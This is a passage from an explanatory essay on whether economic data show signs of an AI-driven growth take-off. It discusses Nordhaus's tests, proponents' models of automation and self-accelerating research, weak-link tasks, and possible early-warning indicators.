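Higher prices could account for some of the recent rise. Both Nordhaus's test and the Lab's tracker measure assets at current cost, so more expensive chips raise information's share even if firms install no more computing power. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that demand from AI firms had been pushing up prices, including those of memory chips, for two years. The six companies it named committed about $300 billion to capital investment in 2025.

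Rising chip prices also count against a take-off under the price test that Nordhaus dropped after 2015. In a take-off, the price of capital goods relative to wages should fall at an increasing pace. In the 2015 version, it fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–90 and 1.5% in 1990–2000, but by only 0.5% after 2000. In the model, a take-off depends on each round of investment buying more computing for the same money. A shortage of memory chips works against that, although the shortage may be temporary and a take-off would itself bring strong demand for computing.

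A boom can also raise information capital's share of total capital without speeding up growth in the whole economy, if it displaces other investment. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that the AI sector's demand for capital raises financing costs and crowds out investment elsewhere, especially in capital-intensive industries.

A building boom can lift growth as long as spending on it keeps increasing, whereas a take-off requires the growth rate itself to keep rising. So far the output data show neither a lift in growth nor a steadily rising growth rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in 2025 capital input in private non-farm business grew by 2.7% and output grew by 2.6%, more slowly than in 2024. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still found output growth near its historical average.

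## Replies from proponents of explosive growth

Few people who expect explosive growth have answered Nordhaus directly. Robin Hanson responded to the early draft and largely accepted the result. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he counted six predictions, four of which had the wrong sign, and added that the best estimates of the elasticity were also below one. But he attributed the failure to the model, wrote that other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

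A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Nordhaus's paper rejected the whole approach, arguing that AI that improves itself after crossing some threshold is "almost by definition invisible in present data". Another online commenter accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity happening soon. Based only on such economic arguments, the commenter put the chance of one by 2100 at probably under 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of one much sooner.

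The fuller case for explosive growth comes from three longer works. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weighed a dozen arguments for and against. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the growth models, and their 2025 revision discusses Nordhaus's tests. Trammell and Korinek accept his findings and report that updating his analysis to 2025 does not change them, but they disagree with him about how much the findings show about the future.

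### Machines that can do all the work

Nordhaus estimated how well past equipment replaced workers. Proponents of explosive growth are concerned with AI that can do any job a person can, and they see no reason for it to have the same elasticity of substitution.

A simple example shows how little the economy might reveal beforehand. Suppose output requires a large number of equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts y of each task:

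Y = 1/(average of 1/y)

When machines can do a task in unlimited amounts, 1/y is zero for that task, so the task adds nothing to the average. If that happens to a fraction b of the tasks, and the labour on each remaining task stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − b). If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the factor is 1/(1 − b)².

| Tasks that machines do for free | Rise in output, labour per task fixed | Rise in output, workers move |
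|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

If machines take over another percentage point of tasks each year and labour per task stays fixed, output grows by 2% a year when half the tasks are automated, which would look normal. Growth reaches 5% when 80% are automated, 10% at 90% and 20% at 95%.

Two of Nordhaus's tests would be misleading throughout automation. At any stage, the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.5, well below the value he required. Because automated tasks are free, they earn no income, and labour receives all of it until the last task is automated. Real machines cost money, so capital's share would not be zero, but it needn't climb steadily towards 80% either.

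Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how fast the economy could grow once AI replaces workers. If an AI system that does one person's work costs about $15,000 to build, and society saves 20% of its output, the economy grows by more than 30% a year. This growth requires no further technical progress, because the economy can build workers as it now builds machines. They arrived at $15,000 by dividing a rough estimate of the brain's computing speed by the price of hardware, so the figure assumes that the software is as efficient as the brain.

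Nordhaus conceded part of this in 2017. He argued that the singularity would replace human intelligence, unlike steam and electricity, which multiplied human work. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, he wrote, but cutting it from one to none makes productivity infinite. He also thought that if machines took over the job of automating tasks, they could automate old tasks faster than innovation created new ones. The argument that innovation will always provide people with work would then fail. He called this possibility "highly speculative" and left it out of his equations.

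Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) modelled a similar process in *Data-Driven Automation*. They assumed that performing a task generates data, which makes machines better at that task and sometimes at related ones. Better machines take over more tasks, and production generates more data. If capital can accumulate, this leads to infinite output in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and additional data brings steeply diminishing returns. They noted that, unlike Nordhaus's result, theirs does not require capital and labour to be elastic substitutes at any point along the way. Wages also stagnate in the long run in their model, whereas they soar in Nordhaus's simulation.

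### Why the last tasks matter

The main answer to this argument is that some tasks will stay with people for a long time. Nordhaus himself wrote that AI would have to lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children and select presidential candidates. He expected at least one human occupation to survive, protecting people from the machines, and compared it with the 5% of output that goes to defence. If 5% of tasks remained human, output in the example above could rise at most 20-fold, or 400-fold if everyone moved into that work. Either increase would be enormous, but growth would eventually stop.

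Economists now call such tasks "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argued that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which one. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) noted that Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

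Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the subsequent growth in US total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred. Improving machines at tasks they already did contributed little by itself. This also counts against Nordhaus's model, in which technology improves machines but never gives them new tasks.

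They then simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines take over the last weak links.

These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks firms had automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT. They called this step "heroic" and warned that the numbers may change. Less than three weeks before the March 2026 version of their paper, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cited quite different figures from it: output 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

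Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues mainly that Jones and Tonetti's projected growth is too slow. Their fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, while the post predicts at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner. Even 13% would be several times the fastest growth the United States has sustained, so weak links alone don't guarantee slow growth over the next few decades.

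Farboodi and colleagues also found that if the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people perform falls as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decline. For example, it might be 10% after 20 years, 5% after 40 and 2.5% after 80. People keep these tasks, even where machines could do them, because their labor costs less than the computing power needed to replace it.

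Trammell and Korinek gave two reasons to doubt that the tail would hold back growth forever. First, people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that match all of them could also do any new task that people invent. Second, machines could start driving growth before they do every task. If the range of tasks open to machines expands faster than the supply of machines, people still do some tasks that machines could do. Each additional machine then replaces a worker, so the two are perfect substitutes at the margin.

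Some proponents allowed that people might still want human childcare workers, athletes or clergy. Whether this would limit measured growth depends on what share of their budgets people would spend on these services, which nobody can estimate from present data.

### Research that speeds itself up

Proponents regard the fixed rate of technical progress in Nordhaus's model as a serious omission, since AI that can do research could help to build its successor. Their models usually describe research with an equation of this kind:

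g(A) = c × R^λ/A^φ

R is the amount of research, c is a constant, λ measures how much additional researchers help, and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that λ/φ is about one third for the US economy. At that value, once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2³ = 8 times as much research.

If AI takes over research but production still needs people, doubling technology roughly doubles output and the resources available for research. Growth slows because research needs eight times the resources to keep technology growing at the same rate. Trammell and Korinek calculated that automating research alone would raise long-run growth from one third of the population growth rate to one half. If the population grows by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%. Diminishing returns are therefore a good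 answer to the claim that automated research must lead to an explosion.

They are a much weaker answer if machines do the production as well. Better technology then raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again and pay for still more research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, growth explodes if

λ/φ + α > 1

where α is the weight on capital from Nordhaus's model. With their figure of 0.32 for λ/φ, α has to exceed 0.68. Capital's share of income, his measure of α, would reach 68% in about 57 years at the pace he projected, compared with 83 years for his own threshold of 80%. Growth would only begin to accelerate at that point, and only if machines were already doing all the research. But including research would bring his date forward by decades.

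The ratio also varies between fields. Trammell and Korinek reported that semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce, which implies a ratio near five if none of that growth came from progress in other fields. They cited an estimate above one for AI software. With a ratio above one, automated research could accelerate without any contribution from production.

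But research may also depend on experiments that must be done in sequence, or on information that only real economic activity generates. In that case, millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting. Bloom's method can't settle this, because it estimates only the ratio of λ to φ, which could be the same whether both are high or both are low.

Even with a low ratio, automated research could cause a temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek estimated that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. Such a surge might last long enough to produce the machines that automate everything else.

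### Ten thousand years of growth

Nordhaus drew most of his trends from US data after 1948. Davidson started from estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, which show growth speeding up. The growth rate passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Compared with that record, a few decades of steady growth look like a small sample.

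However, the pattern has already failed once. If the time needed for a tenfold rise in the growth rate had shrunk again by the same proportion, the next rise would have taken about 40 years, and the world economy would have been growing by 30% a year in the 1940s. Davidson acknowledged that models fitted to the long record predict faster growth since 1960 than occurred.

Davidson attributed the end of accelerating growth to a change in population growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population, which ended this feedback loop. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by roughly 2% a year since then. Davidson argued that AI could restore the loop, because an economy can use its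 output to create more AI workers, much as it once used food to support more people.

The evidence for the old loop is suggestive but thin. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. A random ordering of five regions would match perfectly one time in 120. But as Davidson noted, Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, and the ancient figures are very uncertain. Most studies of long-run growth instead describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution.

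Davidson's history therefore gives a reason to expect growth to accelerate if AI can replace people in both production and research, but it provides no evidence about whether or when AI will do so. If AI does not, his preferred theory predicts slower growth this century because the population, and with it the number of researchers, will grow more slowly. He concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100.

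### How much warning the data would give

Nordhaus believed that a singularity would "flash warning signals" and give people time to prepare, and in his own model it would. Running his equations with a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and an initial capital share of 30% roughly reproduces his simulation. Growth takes 45 to 50 years to rise from 5% a year to 20%, and about 20 years to rise from 10% to 20%. Capital's share passes one half about 25 years before growth reaches 20%.

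But this long warning comes from keeping the elasticity at 1.25 throughout. In the task example, the elasticity stays at 0.5 until the machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek wrote that theories in which AI research sets off the change predict "minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators". If they are right, ordinary statistics can't be evidence for or against an imminent take-off, because they would look the same either way.

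Trammell and Korinek also described an economy in which robots can already do all work but cost too much. If a robot that replaces one worker costs $1 million, and investors need a return of 15% a year before depreciation, nobody builds robots until wages reach $150,000 a year. If wages start at $75,000 and grow by 2% a year, that takes about 35 years, during which growth and capital's share of income stay constant. All the trend tests would be negative until robots became profitable.

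If robots stayed at the same price, though, the take-off would be gradual, because capital's share would rise slowly from its old level and growth would rise with it. A sudden take-off would require robots to become much cheaper within a few years, so the best warning in this economy is the cost of a robot relative to the wage of the worker it replaces. Nordhaus's closest equivalent, which he dropped after 2015, was the price of capital goods relative to wages, and even that would not reflect a machine that was not yet on sale.

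The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added indicators to its tracker that might respond earlier, including the ten-year real interest rate. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. The rate can give early warning only if investors expect the change. In July 2026 the Lab rated the indicator "mild evidence", up from "neutral" in an earlier version, although its description of the data was the same in both.

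Another of the Lab's indicators measures how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up, across the whole supply chain, as income for capital instead of labour. A figure of 100% would mean that machines were building machines with no human help. For electronics, where this might begin, the figure was flat or falling slightly.
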